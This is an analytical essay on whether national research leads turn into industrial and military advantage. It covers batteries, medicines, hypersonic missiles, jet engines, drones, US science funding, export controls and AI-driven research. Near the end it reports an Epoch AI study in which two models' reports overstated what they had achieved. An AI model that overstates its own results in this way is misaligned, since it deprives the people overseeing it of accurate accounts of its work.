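Turning a laboratory battery into one that can be sold at a profit takes years, and most of that work happens in the factory. A drug candidate is already the product, and the remaining work is to show that it is safe and effective in clinical trials, which are themselves research that companies often publish. The patent covers the molecule, so a rival with a cheaper factory cannot simply make the same drug. LFP was also patented, but any company that did not want to pay could use another kind of cathode.

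Medicines whose patents have expired support this explanation. Once anyone may make a drug, its price collapses and production moves to the cheapest experienced manufacturers, many of them in India and China. The drug's science and country of origin have not changed, but without the patent the business works much more like the battery business. Laursen and Salter's finding that science seemed to help pharmaceutical production mainly through patents is consistent with this.

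Comparing industries at one date gives weaker support. The table uses National Science Board figures for eight of the ten research-intensive manufacturing industries the board tracks.

| Industry | Largest producer | Share of world value added, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment, including batteries | China | 55 percent |
| Machinery | China | 36 percent |
| Motor vehicles | China | 32 percent |
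| Computers and electronics, including chips | China | 30 percent |
| Chemicals other than medicines | China | 29 percent |
| Aircraft and spacecraft | United States | 51 percent |
| Medical and dental instruments | United States | 35 percent |
| Pharmaceuticals | United States | 28 percent |

China's five leads need no special explanation, because it is the largest manufacturer of most things, although they do fit its research leadership in chemistry, engineering and materials science. The United States leads research in the health sciences, which could explain its leads in medicines and medical instruments. Research cannot explain the largest American lead, in aircraft, because China is far ahead in influential research on aircraft engines. Like medicines, aircraft need regulators' approval, and airlines will not buy an engine without a long safety record, so a newcomer with lower costs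 does not win customers quickly.

Small countries fit the forecast worst. Switzerland publishes a tiny share of the world's biomedical papers but has two of the largest drug companies, Roche and Novartis. Roche owns Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, whose laboratories are near San Francisco. Genentech's drugs draw on American science and scientists, but a good part of the profit goes to Roche's headquarters in Basel. National research shares may forecast medicines better than they forecast batteries, but a rich company can still benefit from another country's research lead by buying companies there.

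## Does a research lead become military power?

Batteries and medicines have to win customers, but a weapon mostly has one, the government, which also pays for much of the research behind it. When a state decides to build a new weapon, related research may therefore appear in scientific journals years before the weapon is ready. ASPI made this argument in 2026 about Iran, whose drones were then hitting targets across the Gulf. ASPI considers published research one of the few strategic indicators that change before capability does, because the knowledge behind weapons builds up in the open while they are being developed.

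In 2023, ASPI analysts concluded that China led research in 19 of 23 technologies, with a "commanding lead" in hypersonics, and that the United States and its allies might never catch up in some, as Seldin (2023) reported in *China Establishing 'Commanding Lead' with Key Military Technologies*.

### Hypersonic missiles

A hypersonic weapon flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Ballistic missiles also reach that speed, but they follow a predictable arc. A glide vehicle separates from its rocket and steers through the upper atmosphere, so defenders find out late where it is going.

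China has led in both hypersonic research and hypersonic weapons. Its DF-17, which carries a glide vehicle, entered service in 2019, according to the Council on Geostrategy's *Hypersonic weapon systems*, which forecast the first American equivalent for 2025. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) gives the DF-17 a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres and lists the DF-27, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, as fielded. It also says China has "the world's leading hypersonic missile arsenal", as quoted in Erickson's *The Pentagon's New China Report* (2025). The US Air Force recently gave Lockheed Martin a $694 million contract to produce a new air-launched hypersonic missile, according to Fulco's *US-China-Russia Hypersonic Weapons Race Accelerates*.

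The forecast held, but research papers would have added little to the warning Washington already had from China's flight tests. JAPCC's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2021) reports that China flew the DF-17's glide vehicle several times between 2014 and 2018. Before those flights, according to ASPI's *A progress report on hypersonics* (2024), the usual view was that hypersonic weapons would always be a thing of the future.

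The glider's route was new in 2021. *China stuns West with hypersonic missile test* (Benoit, Hecker and Roxburgh, 2021) reported that the glider went around the world and then fired a missile in flight over the South China Sea. A weapon that flies 1,500 kilometres and one that circles the globe need much of the same research on heat shields and steering, so nobody could have told from papers on those subjects which one China would test.

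Older papers would have led to the wrong prediction. In 2005 China produced almost none of the influential research in ASPI's category for aircraft engines and hypersonics, yet in 2014 it was testing a glide vehicle, and by 2019 it had one in service. China seems to have developed the research and the weapon over the same period.

China's research lead in missiles and its military power in them probably both came from a decision to build missiles. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* quotes Erickson, a China specialist at the US Naval War College, who says conventional missiles became a Chinese priority in the early 1990s, after the Gulf War showed what American precision weapons could do. By 2014 missiles were one of the few areas in which Chinese applied research was good enough for modern weapons, according to *Factors influencing the advancement of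 China's military technology*, testimony published by the USCC, a US congressional commission.

The United States led hypersonic research before China but did less with its lead. It was the main developer of hypersonic vehicles from the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s onwards, according to the Hudson Institute's *The US Needs a Hypersonic Capability Now*. Until 2019 a treaty with Moscow barred it from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, like the DF-17. But the treaty allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft, so it can't fully explain why the United States did less. American leaders seem to have given hypersonic weapons little priority until China had flown one.

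Defence agencies monitor published research. *On the evolution of research in hypersonics* (Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier, 2022), by researchers at two Canadian government bodies, including the defence research agency, covers 17,075 papers from 2000 to 2020. Yearly output almost tripled over that period, though part of the rise may reflect better database coverage. Output levelled off between 2017 and 2020, as China was putting its hypersonic missile into service. Chinese output may have risen while output elsewhere fell, even though the worldwide total was flat. Researchers may also publish less as their work gets closer to a weapon.

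China keeps finding new uses for hypersonic missiles. The Straits Times' *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away* (2026) describes glide vehicles that carry air-to-air missiles. Their long flight time makes aiming difficult, and an enemy could mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. According to the Ukrainian news agency УНН (2026), American intelligence expects China to have 4,000 hypersonic missiles by 2035, but experts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) consider that figure too high. European Security & Defence's *Mach beyond the technical edge of hypersonic missiles* (2025) doubts that the missiles are worth their cost. At best, a research count can forecast that a state will have a weapon, but not that the weapon will be useful.

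### Jet engines

ASPI counts engines and hypersonics as one field, and China's 75 percent share of research in that field fits its strength in missiles. The same share would also predict a Chinese lead in jet engines, but David Lin, the specialist quoted in the *Nature* article on e-mc2.gr, says that Chinese engines "have yet to match the performance, reliability or durability" of the best American and European ones.

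The gas that drives a modern turbine is hot enough to melt its metal blades. Engineers protect the blades by blowing cooler air through channels inside them and coating them with ceramic. They cast each blade as a single crystal, because hot metal under stress slowly gives way along the boundaries between crystals. The blades spin more than ten thousand times a minute, a fraction of a millimetre from the casing. The gap must be narrow enough to avoid wasting fuel but wide enough that the blades don't scrape.

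Some engine-makers also fuse the blades and rotor into one piece, called a "blisk", to save weight. Two Chinese institutions reported making one from two layers of titanium alloy by laser 3D printing, according to ISIC Japan's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021). Such a result makes a good paper, but a manufacturer needs thousands of identical blisks that will survive years of use.

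Reliability is harder still. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. If p is the chance of failure on each flight and n the number of flights, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fighter's single engine has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on each flight, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 flights is 63 percent. Testing takes years because engineers need about 3,000 flights, or equivalent runs on the ground, without a single failure to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. If an engine does fail, they have to find the cause, change the design and start testing again.

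Missiles can be less reliable than engines because each missile flies only once and a commander can fire more than one at a target. If one in ten fails, firing two still gives a 99 percent chance that at least one will work. This is probably the main reason why similar research strength has given China leading missiles but not leading engines.

China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM International, an American-French company. The forecast may still come true for engines, because most of China's research lead is recent and a new engine can take 15 years or more to develop.

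### Can a rival simply copy?

A country that is behind in research might still build advanced weapons by copying them. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that latecomers benefit from an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use the leaders' research for free. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying has become much harder. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to match American jet fighters.

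Their explanation is complexity. A modern fighter combines many subsystems, and a change to one can upset the others. Ten subsystems form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 100 form 4,950. Engineers find many of these problems only by trial and error, and much of what they learn is tacit. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter, who wrote with colleagues that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

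Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, largely agrees but thinks they understate other barriers. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he argues that governments impose export controls because technological barriers alone are not high enough. He adds that technology also spreads legally because even great powers buy weapons from one another, as China did with Russian fighters and engines. If Farley is right, China lags partly because others refused to sell it technology, as with chips.

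Hypersonic missiles raise a different objection to Gilli and Gilli's theory, which explains why it is hard to overtake an experienced maker of a complex machine but is less useful where no country has much experience. China had no American hypersonic missile to copy. Trimble, in *Has China Caught Up To U.S. Fighter Engine Technology?*, notes that China has also fielded an air-to-air missile that outranges its most advanced American rival. China has also advanced since 2019. Two Chinese companies flew prototypes of sixth-generation fighters in December 2024, and the Pentagon expects such aircraft to be in service by 2035.

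If Gilli and Gilli are right about complex weapons, a country that leads in published research leads in the kind of knowledge that rivals can most easily use.

### Iran's drones and submarines

Iran ranked fourth in influential research on drones, swarming and collaborative robots in 2011–2015, according to The Strategist. Its Shahed-136 attack drone later became one of the best-known weapons of the war in Ukraine. ASPI says Iran published its priorities, then "research followed, and weapons followed the research". Its most specific evidence is that researchers linked to Sharif University of Technology in Tehran published work in 2018 on cheap satellite-navigation receivers that resist jamming, and the Shahed carries an Iranian module, called Nasir, that resists jamming in the same way.

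Most of the drone depends little on recent science. It is made largely of fibreglass and composite honeycomb, cruises at about 185 kilometres an hour, and uses a copy of a German four-cylinder piston engine, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iran's Shahed Drones* (2026). Many of its other parts are ordinary commercial components. Iran also copied a captured American stealth drone, but those copies are different aircraft from this one, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Who Copied Who*.

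It is also doubtful that the research came before the drones. IISS's *UAVs, ISR, deterrence and war* (2026) dates the start of Iran's drone work to its war with Iraq in the 1980s, long before the papers that ASPI counts. The drones' recent improvement in accuracy may have come from abroad. In The National's *Iran relies on Chinese and Russian tech to give drones 'pinpoint accuracy'* (2026), Robert Tollast of RUSI, a British defence think tank, attributes much of Iran's military development to its alliance with Russia.

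Cheap drones can do great damage. In March 2026 Iranian drones destroyed at least five American refuelling aircraft at a base in Saudi Arabia and set fire to a fuel depot at Dubai's main airport, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026). To build drones like these, a country needs competent engineers, access to parts and the will to produce them in large numbers. Dozens of countries have the science, so research rankings are a poor guide to which of them will build them.

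Iran has ranked third for a decade in research on air-independent propulsion, but it has no submarine with the technology that is confirmed to be in service. Air-independent propulsion lets a submarine without a nuclear reactor stay submerged for weeks. Iran showed a design for such a submarine in 2024. Sweden has had them since the 1990s.

ASPI chose the Shahed as an example after it had become famous, and ASPI's broader ranking matches military strength poorly. Iran ranks 11th across all 74 technologies, ahead of France, which builds its own nuclear submarines, fighter engines and nuclear missiles.

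### What secrecy hides

Paper counts leave out classified work, which matters more in weapons than in any other field. If American companies do most of their hypersonics research in secret, China's share of published papers overstates its lead. But China also keeps work secret, so its effort may be larger than its papers suggest. Nobody outside the two governments can say which country's secret work is larger. Even open records can be disguised. Lerner and colleagues, who compared open patents with declassified ones, quote a report that light-source specialists filed patents for the Chinese Academy of Sciences under aliases.

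Secrecy can also reveal what a country is working on. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build an atomic bomb. A count of published papers would have wrongly suggested that American interest in fission was collapsing just as the Manhattan Project was beginning.

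Publishing research openly can help a rival build weapons from it. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how radar waves scatter from edges. Engineers at the American company Lockheed used it in the 1970s to design the first stealth aircraft.

### Having a weapon and using it well

Armed forces gain little from a weapon until they have enough of it, train people to use it and change how they fight. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that military innovations spread faster when they cost less and require less reorganisation. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require new kinds of crews, training and command, so few navies have mastered them. Britain pioneered the carrier, but Japan and the United States used it most effectively in the Second World War.

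China's aircraft carriers show how long it takes to turn equipment into military power. Its navy commissioned the first in 2012 and operated two together for the first time in October 2024, according to the Pentagon. The Pentagon also notes that China's forces have not fought in decades and went from 1999 to 2020 without a new generation of operational doctrine. Corruption investigations have led to the removal of senior commanders. Erickson reports that, in the Pentagon's view, scandals in the rocket force, which operates the land-based missiles, may be making China's leaders doubt the force's readiness.

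Ukraine is the opposite case. It produces little science, but war has forced it to adopt drones faster than almost any other country, and it has created a separate branch of its armed forces to operate them. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that the ability to design, make, field and adapt such systems quickly now strongly affects how well an army fights. Ding makes a similar point about economies. Both ideas are hard to apply in advance, since few people in 2021 would have picked Ukraine as a leader in military drones.

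### Which weapons research can forecast

Research is most informative about weapons that depend on difficult new science, are effective when used once or in small numbers, and have a government determined to pay for them. Hypersonic missiles meet all three conditions, and quantum sensors for finding submarines might. Even then, papers are better evidence of what a state wants than of when it will succeed. Analysts should read them alongside flight tests, budgets and factory construction.

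A research lead in engines, and probably in quiet submarines, is at most a sign of military power that may come in 15 or 20 years. A lead adds little for cheap drones, because the science is now widely available.

Autonomous weapons are the next useful test. In March 2026, ASPI raised its ratings of China's research leads in advanced robotics and autonomous systems to high risk. These weapons need new software, soldiers who trust them, and cheap hardware, which Chinese factories already make in huge numbers. If China fields them first, its manufacturing will be as good an explanation as its research. Better evidence that research mattered would be Chinese drones that keep working under jamming when American drones of similar cost do not.

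## How could today's division of research leadership shape long-run competition?

China now spends about as much on research and development as the United States, while American public research is in its second year of disruption. Neither change will show up in products for a decade or more. The effect on competition will then depend on whether research leads turn into industrial leads, as they have in some technologies but not others.

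### Money and students

China spent $1.028 trillion on R&D in 2024 and the United States $1.009 trillion, according to NCSES figures that adjust for lower prices in China. Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026) converts China's 2025 total of 3.93 trillion yuan to about $585 billion at the market exchange rate and still ranks China second. The adjusted figure is better for comparing spending on salaries, because a Chinese engineer costs less than an American one. It overstates how much China can spend on imported instruments, which cost much the same everywhere.

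China also spends a larger share of its R&D money on experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes. The share is about 67 percent in the United States and 81 percent in China. Based on the adjusted 2024 totals, that leaves roughly $330 billion for basic and applied research in the United States and $190 billion in China. But China's spending on basic research grew by 13.3 percent in 2025, and at that rate it would double in under six years.

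Congress has blocked most of the cuts President Trump requested. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, he asked to cut R&D funding by 55 percent at the NSF and 41 percent at the NIH. Congress cut it by 3 percent at the NSF and raised it by 1 percent at the NIH, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). For 2027 he requested cuts of 54.7 percent at the NSF and 12.8 percent at the NIH, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut for the NSF, while Senate appropriators proposed a small increase, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). The funding deadline is 11 December.

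The agencies have nevertheless made far fewer grants. The NSF expected to make about 6,100 new awards in fiscal 2026, 46 percent below the 2021 to 2024 average and the fewest since the early 1980s, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Nature* story. One reason is that $1 billion of the NSF's $8.8 billion budget went into a central account that its core programmes could not use. Awards in materials science, which matters for chips and batteries, fell sharply (Zhang, 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*).

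The NSF has also started to pay for most grants in full at the outset instead of year by year. For example, an agency with 100 units a year that makes five-year grants costing one unit a year can start 20 grants every year, while the other 80 units go to grants from earlier years. If it switches to paying for new grants up front, each costs five units, so it can start only four with the remaining 20 units. As the old grants run out, the number climbs back to 20 over four years. Some of the fall in new grants should therefore reverse, but too late for scientists who needed a grant in the meantime.

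The NIH spent its whole grants budget in 2026 but made about 56,600 awards, down from 64,000 in 2024, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) by the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. The number of grants won in open competition fell by 19 percent in 2025, then recovered to within 2 percent of its 2024 level.

Foreign students may be the larger loss. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports that the number of foreign graduate students fell by 15 percent this autumn, based on a survey of about 800 colleges, most of which blamed visa problems. Master's students account for most of the decline. In the previous academic year their number fell by 22 percent, while the number of doctoral students, who do much of the research, rose by 3 percent (Institute of International Education, 2026).

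A fall in the number of doctoral students would matter more. Temporary visa holders earned 54 percent of US engineering doctorates in 2024, and roughly three quarters of such graduates stay in the country for at least five years. So about 86 of every 100 new engineering doctorate recipients stay, 46 of them citizens or permanent residents and 40 of them visa holders. If 15 percent fewer foreign students came and nobody took their places, about 80 would stay, a 7 percent drop.

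### Why the effects would come late

A student who would have started a doctorate in 2026 would have finished in about 2032. In Esposito's data, the typical gap between an NSF-funded paper and a patent that drew on it was eight years, so patents drawing on that student's research might have appeared in about 2040. Paper counts will change sooner, but the first ASPI edition based entirely on research published after 2026 should not appear until 2032. American technology could also do well throughout the early 2030s because of research from the 2010s, so success in those years would not show that the cuts were harmless.

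Lost research capacity would also be slow to rebuild. Wagner notes in *China surpasses US in research spending* that a scientist takes a decade or more to train and that much laboratory know-how exists only in working research groups. Wagner also cites an ITIF estimate that a 20 percent cut in federal R&D would cost the American economy nearly $1 trillion over ten years. That is only about 0.3 percent of what the economy will produce in that time, but most of the harm would come later.

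### If research leads become industrial leads

ASPI's warnings about technology monopolies depend on China's research leads turning into control of products that other countries need. For that to happen on a large scale, Chinese companies would have to keep most of the value of Chinese science, and customers would have to lack other suppliers. Under those conditions, China would hold most of the chokepoints.

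The best new evidence for this view is ITIF (2026), which compared R&D by American and Chinese firms in nine advanced sectors, adjusting for the size of each economy. American firms led in eight of the nine in 2014. By 2024 they had lost the lead in four, and China had narrowed the gap in the others. Company R&D tracks production more closely than papers do, so it is a better sign of industrial strength than ASPI's counts. Production also pays for more research, as it did in the German dye industry, so a lead could be hard to reverse.

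The size adjustment favours China, however, because if one economy is two thirds as large as another, its firms can lead on this measure while spending 30 percent less. A stronger objection is that the United States led research in 60 of ASPI's 64 technologies in 2003–2007, yet the Netherlands came to make the key chipmaking machine, Taiwan to run the best chip factories, and China to lead in batteries. There is little reason to expect China to turn its research into chokepoints much more reliably than the United States did. China also produces only 11 percent of the world's research-intensive services, such as software, compared with 43 percent for the United States.

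### If science stays a common pool

Ding's work on diffusion suggests a different outcome, in which everyone can read the science and countries compete over who makes and uses the resulting technologies. *Tech Edge* (Featherston, 2026), a playbook from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that no single breakthrough will decide the contest and that the United States must learn to build quickly and at scale. Most countries' low retention rates support this view, as do Japan's and Taiwan's successes in chips.

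Even with a common pool of research, a country would still need domestic research to maintain its absorptive capacity, the expertise required to use findings from elsewhere. Wagner concludes that the United States cannot cut its own research and rely on China's. On this view, the cuts would lead it to discover less and make less use of foreign discoveries.

The pool of openly published research may also be shrinking. Wagner notes that American companies have published less and less of their research over four decades, and the leading AI companies now withhold most of what they know about training models. Rivals have to rediscover, buy or steal whatever firms keep to themselves. If this continues, open science would still matter for ordinary technologies, but less at the frontier.

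### If each side specialises

Lockhart and colleagues suggest a third possibility, in which China scales up trends that are already visible (emergence) and the West starts surprising new ones (prescience). They expect this division to have lasting consequences for technological competition. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which began in Texas and were scaled up in China, already fit this pattern. So does the cancer drug ivonescimab, which a Chinese company developed by combining two known ideas.

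Japan and South Korea also lag well behind the West in prescient work, yet both became leaders in memory chips and batteries. A country can therefore do very well by developing other people's ideas. Judging by solar panels and medicines, followers earn more than inventors when products compete mainly on cost, but less when patents protect the invention.

Specialisation fits the present better than the other two scenarios do, but it is probably the least stable, because neither side has to stay in its role. Lockhart and colleagues call China's pattern a deliberate strategy, but publication records cannot reveal intentions, and China's share of prescient papers is rising. China's leaders also want to change its role. Xi Jinping has made basic research a priority, according to Liu (2026) in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*. The American cuts fall on the kind of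 open-ended research that starts new trends.

The three scenarios imply different things for each technology.

| | Research leads become industrial leads | Science stays a common pool | Each side specialises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Chinese models overtake American ones by the early 2030s | Many countries have good models, and the one that uses them most widely gains most | American companies introduce new methods and Chinese companies match them cheaply within months |
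| Chips | China builds its own advanced machines and leads in new materials | Practice decides, so Taiwan and the Netherlands keep their positions for a long time | New kinds of device come from the West, and China makes the established ones in volume |
| Energy | China extends its lead to the next generation of batteries | China leads for now, but others can enter if they create enough demand | Western laboratories find new battery chemistries that Chinese factories then produce |
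| Biotechnology | China invents and sells the most important new drugs | Companies buy rights across borders, and those that run trials and sell the drugs earn most | The West finds new biological targets, and China develops drugs against them faster |

### What restrictions would change

Barriers to scientific exchange would make national research leads matter more. If foreign companies cannot easily use a country's discoveries, more of the benefit goes to its own companies or is lost. Barriers would also disrupt specialisation. Chinese laboratories could not build on Western ideas as easily, and Western scientists would miss the results that China produces at scale, so each side would have to do both kinds of research. Wagner describes a "stockyard paradox", in which measures to protect research weaken the system they are meant to protect. In Esposito's simulation, partial barriers harm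 the United States more than other countries, which supports this warning.

Visa limits work differently, because the people they keep out take their skills elsewhere. Between 2017 and 2023, foreign enrolment rose by 60 to 85 percent at universities in Canada, Britain and Germany but fell by 3 percent in the United States. When a student chooses Munich over Boston, the United States loses talent that China does not necessarily gain. The American government has also proposed that colleges pay at least $70,000 for each foreign graduate who applies to work temporarily in the country. In Alonso's report, 95 percent of colleges said that limits on this work would drive students elsewhere. Colleges have an interest in saying so, but job prospects are a common reason for choosing a country.

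China controls technology exports too. Since 2001 it has kept a catalogue of civilian technologies whose export it bans or restricts, and in July 2025 it added several methods for making lithium-ion batteries, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre. In June 2026 the press reported that Chinese scientists had drawn up a list of 63 more technologies, which The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) presented as a sanctions list.

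The list is less than that. It comes from a research paper published in March by scientists at four government-affiliated institutes, as Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls* explains, and it is not government policy. The scientists proposed that China restrict a technology only if it passes three tests:

- Necessity: the technology is strategically important and China leads the world in it.
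- Feasibility: it is mature enough to control, and buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere.
- Impact: a restriction would not hurt China more than its rivals.

In their trial run, the scientists lacked the time and data to judge the impact or whether buyers could find other suppliers. So the 63, much like the technologies ASPI rates at high risk of monopoly, are areas of Chinese strength, but they are not proven chokepoints. Trivium China, a consultancy, still thinks the paper will influence policy, because Chinese institutes seldom publish such work unless leaders want options.

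If China did restrict many of these technologies, the common pool would shrink and China's research leads would become more valuable as bargaining tools. The restrictions would also give other countries a reason to develop substitutes, an argument Liu makes about American controls. China built its own nuclear weapons and missiles after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in the 1960s, and its own space station after the Americans shut it out of the International Space Station. These examples are all successes picked in hindsight, and each was a state project that did not have to make a profit. By contrast, China has spent decades trying to match Western jet engines. Controls seem to make a country try harder, but they don't guarantee that it succeeds at a reasonable cost.

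Retaliation makes more controls likely. On 8 June 2026 the US Defense Department expanded its list of Chinese military companies, and two weeks later China announced measures against dozens of American firms, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling lists*.

### When a lead in AI produces the science

In all three scenarios, research leads to technology, but technology can also influence research. Pugliese and colleagues found that countries' technologies predicted their later science better than the reverse. AI could strengthen this effect, because a country with the best models can use them to do research.

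On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error led to the withdrawals. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Scientists publish 3.5 million papers each year, so these manuscripts would barely change a national count, but they matter because one company produced them all at once.

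Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof. In other fields someone usually has to run an experiment. If AI can do a share s of the work on a project and does it k times as fast as people, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose American models work ten times as fast as people and Chinese models five times as fast. In a field where AI can do 90 percent of the work, American projects speed up 5.3 times and Chinese ones 3.6 times, so the American projects are nearly 50 percent faster. In a laboratory science where AI can do only 50 percent, they speed up 1.8 and 1.7 times, and the American projects are only about 9 percent faster. In such sciences, better models would matter less than the number of laboratories, which favours China in chemistry and materials.

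The evidence outside mathematics is uneven. It is strong in theoretical computer science, where the results are also proofs, and good for some kinds of prediction. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model predicted hurricane paths five days ahead up to 30 percent better than official forecasts. In biology, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026) reports that about 11 percent of the proteins designed by OpenAI's GPT-6 models attached to their targets in laboratory tests. That rate is useful for a first step, but turning a protein that binds into a medicine takes much more work.

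The evidence is weakest for open-ended research, where the scientist must choose the question and judge the answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent, and their reports overstated the results. Models have improved quickly, so this finding may soon be out of date.

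For now, an American lead in AI should help the United States most in mathematics, software and theory. This advantage may not last, because Chinese models are only months behind and scientists anywhere can download them. Access to chips could preserve more of the advantage, since using AI on thousands of problems at once takes a lot of computing power.

Governments may also keep the most valuable research results from being published. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Research like this could give a country a military advantage without adding to its count of published papers.
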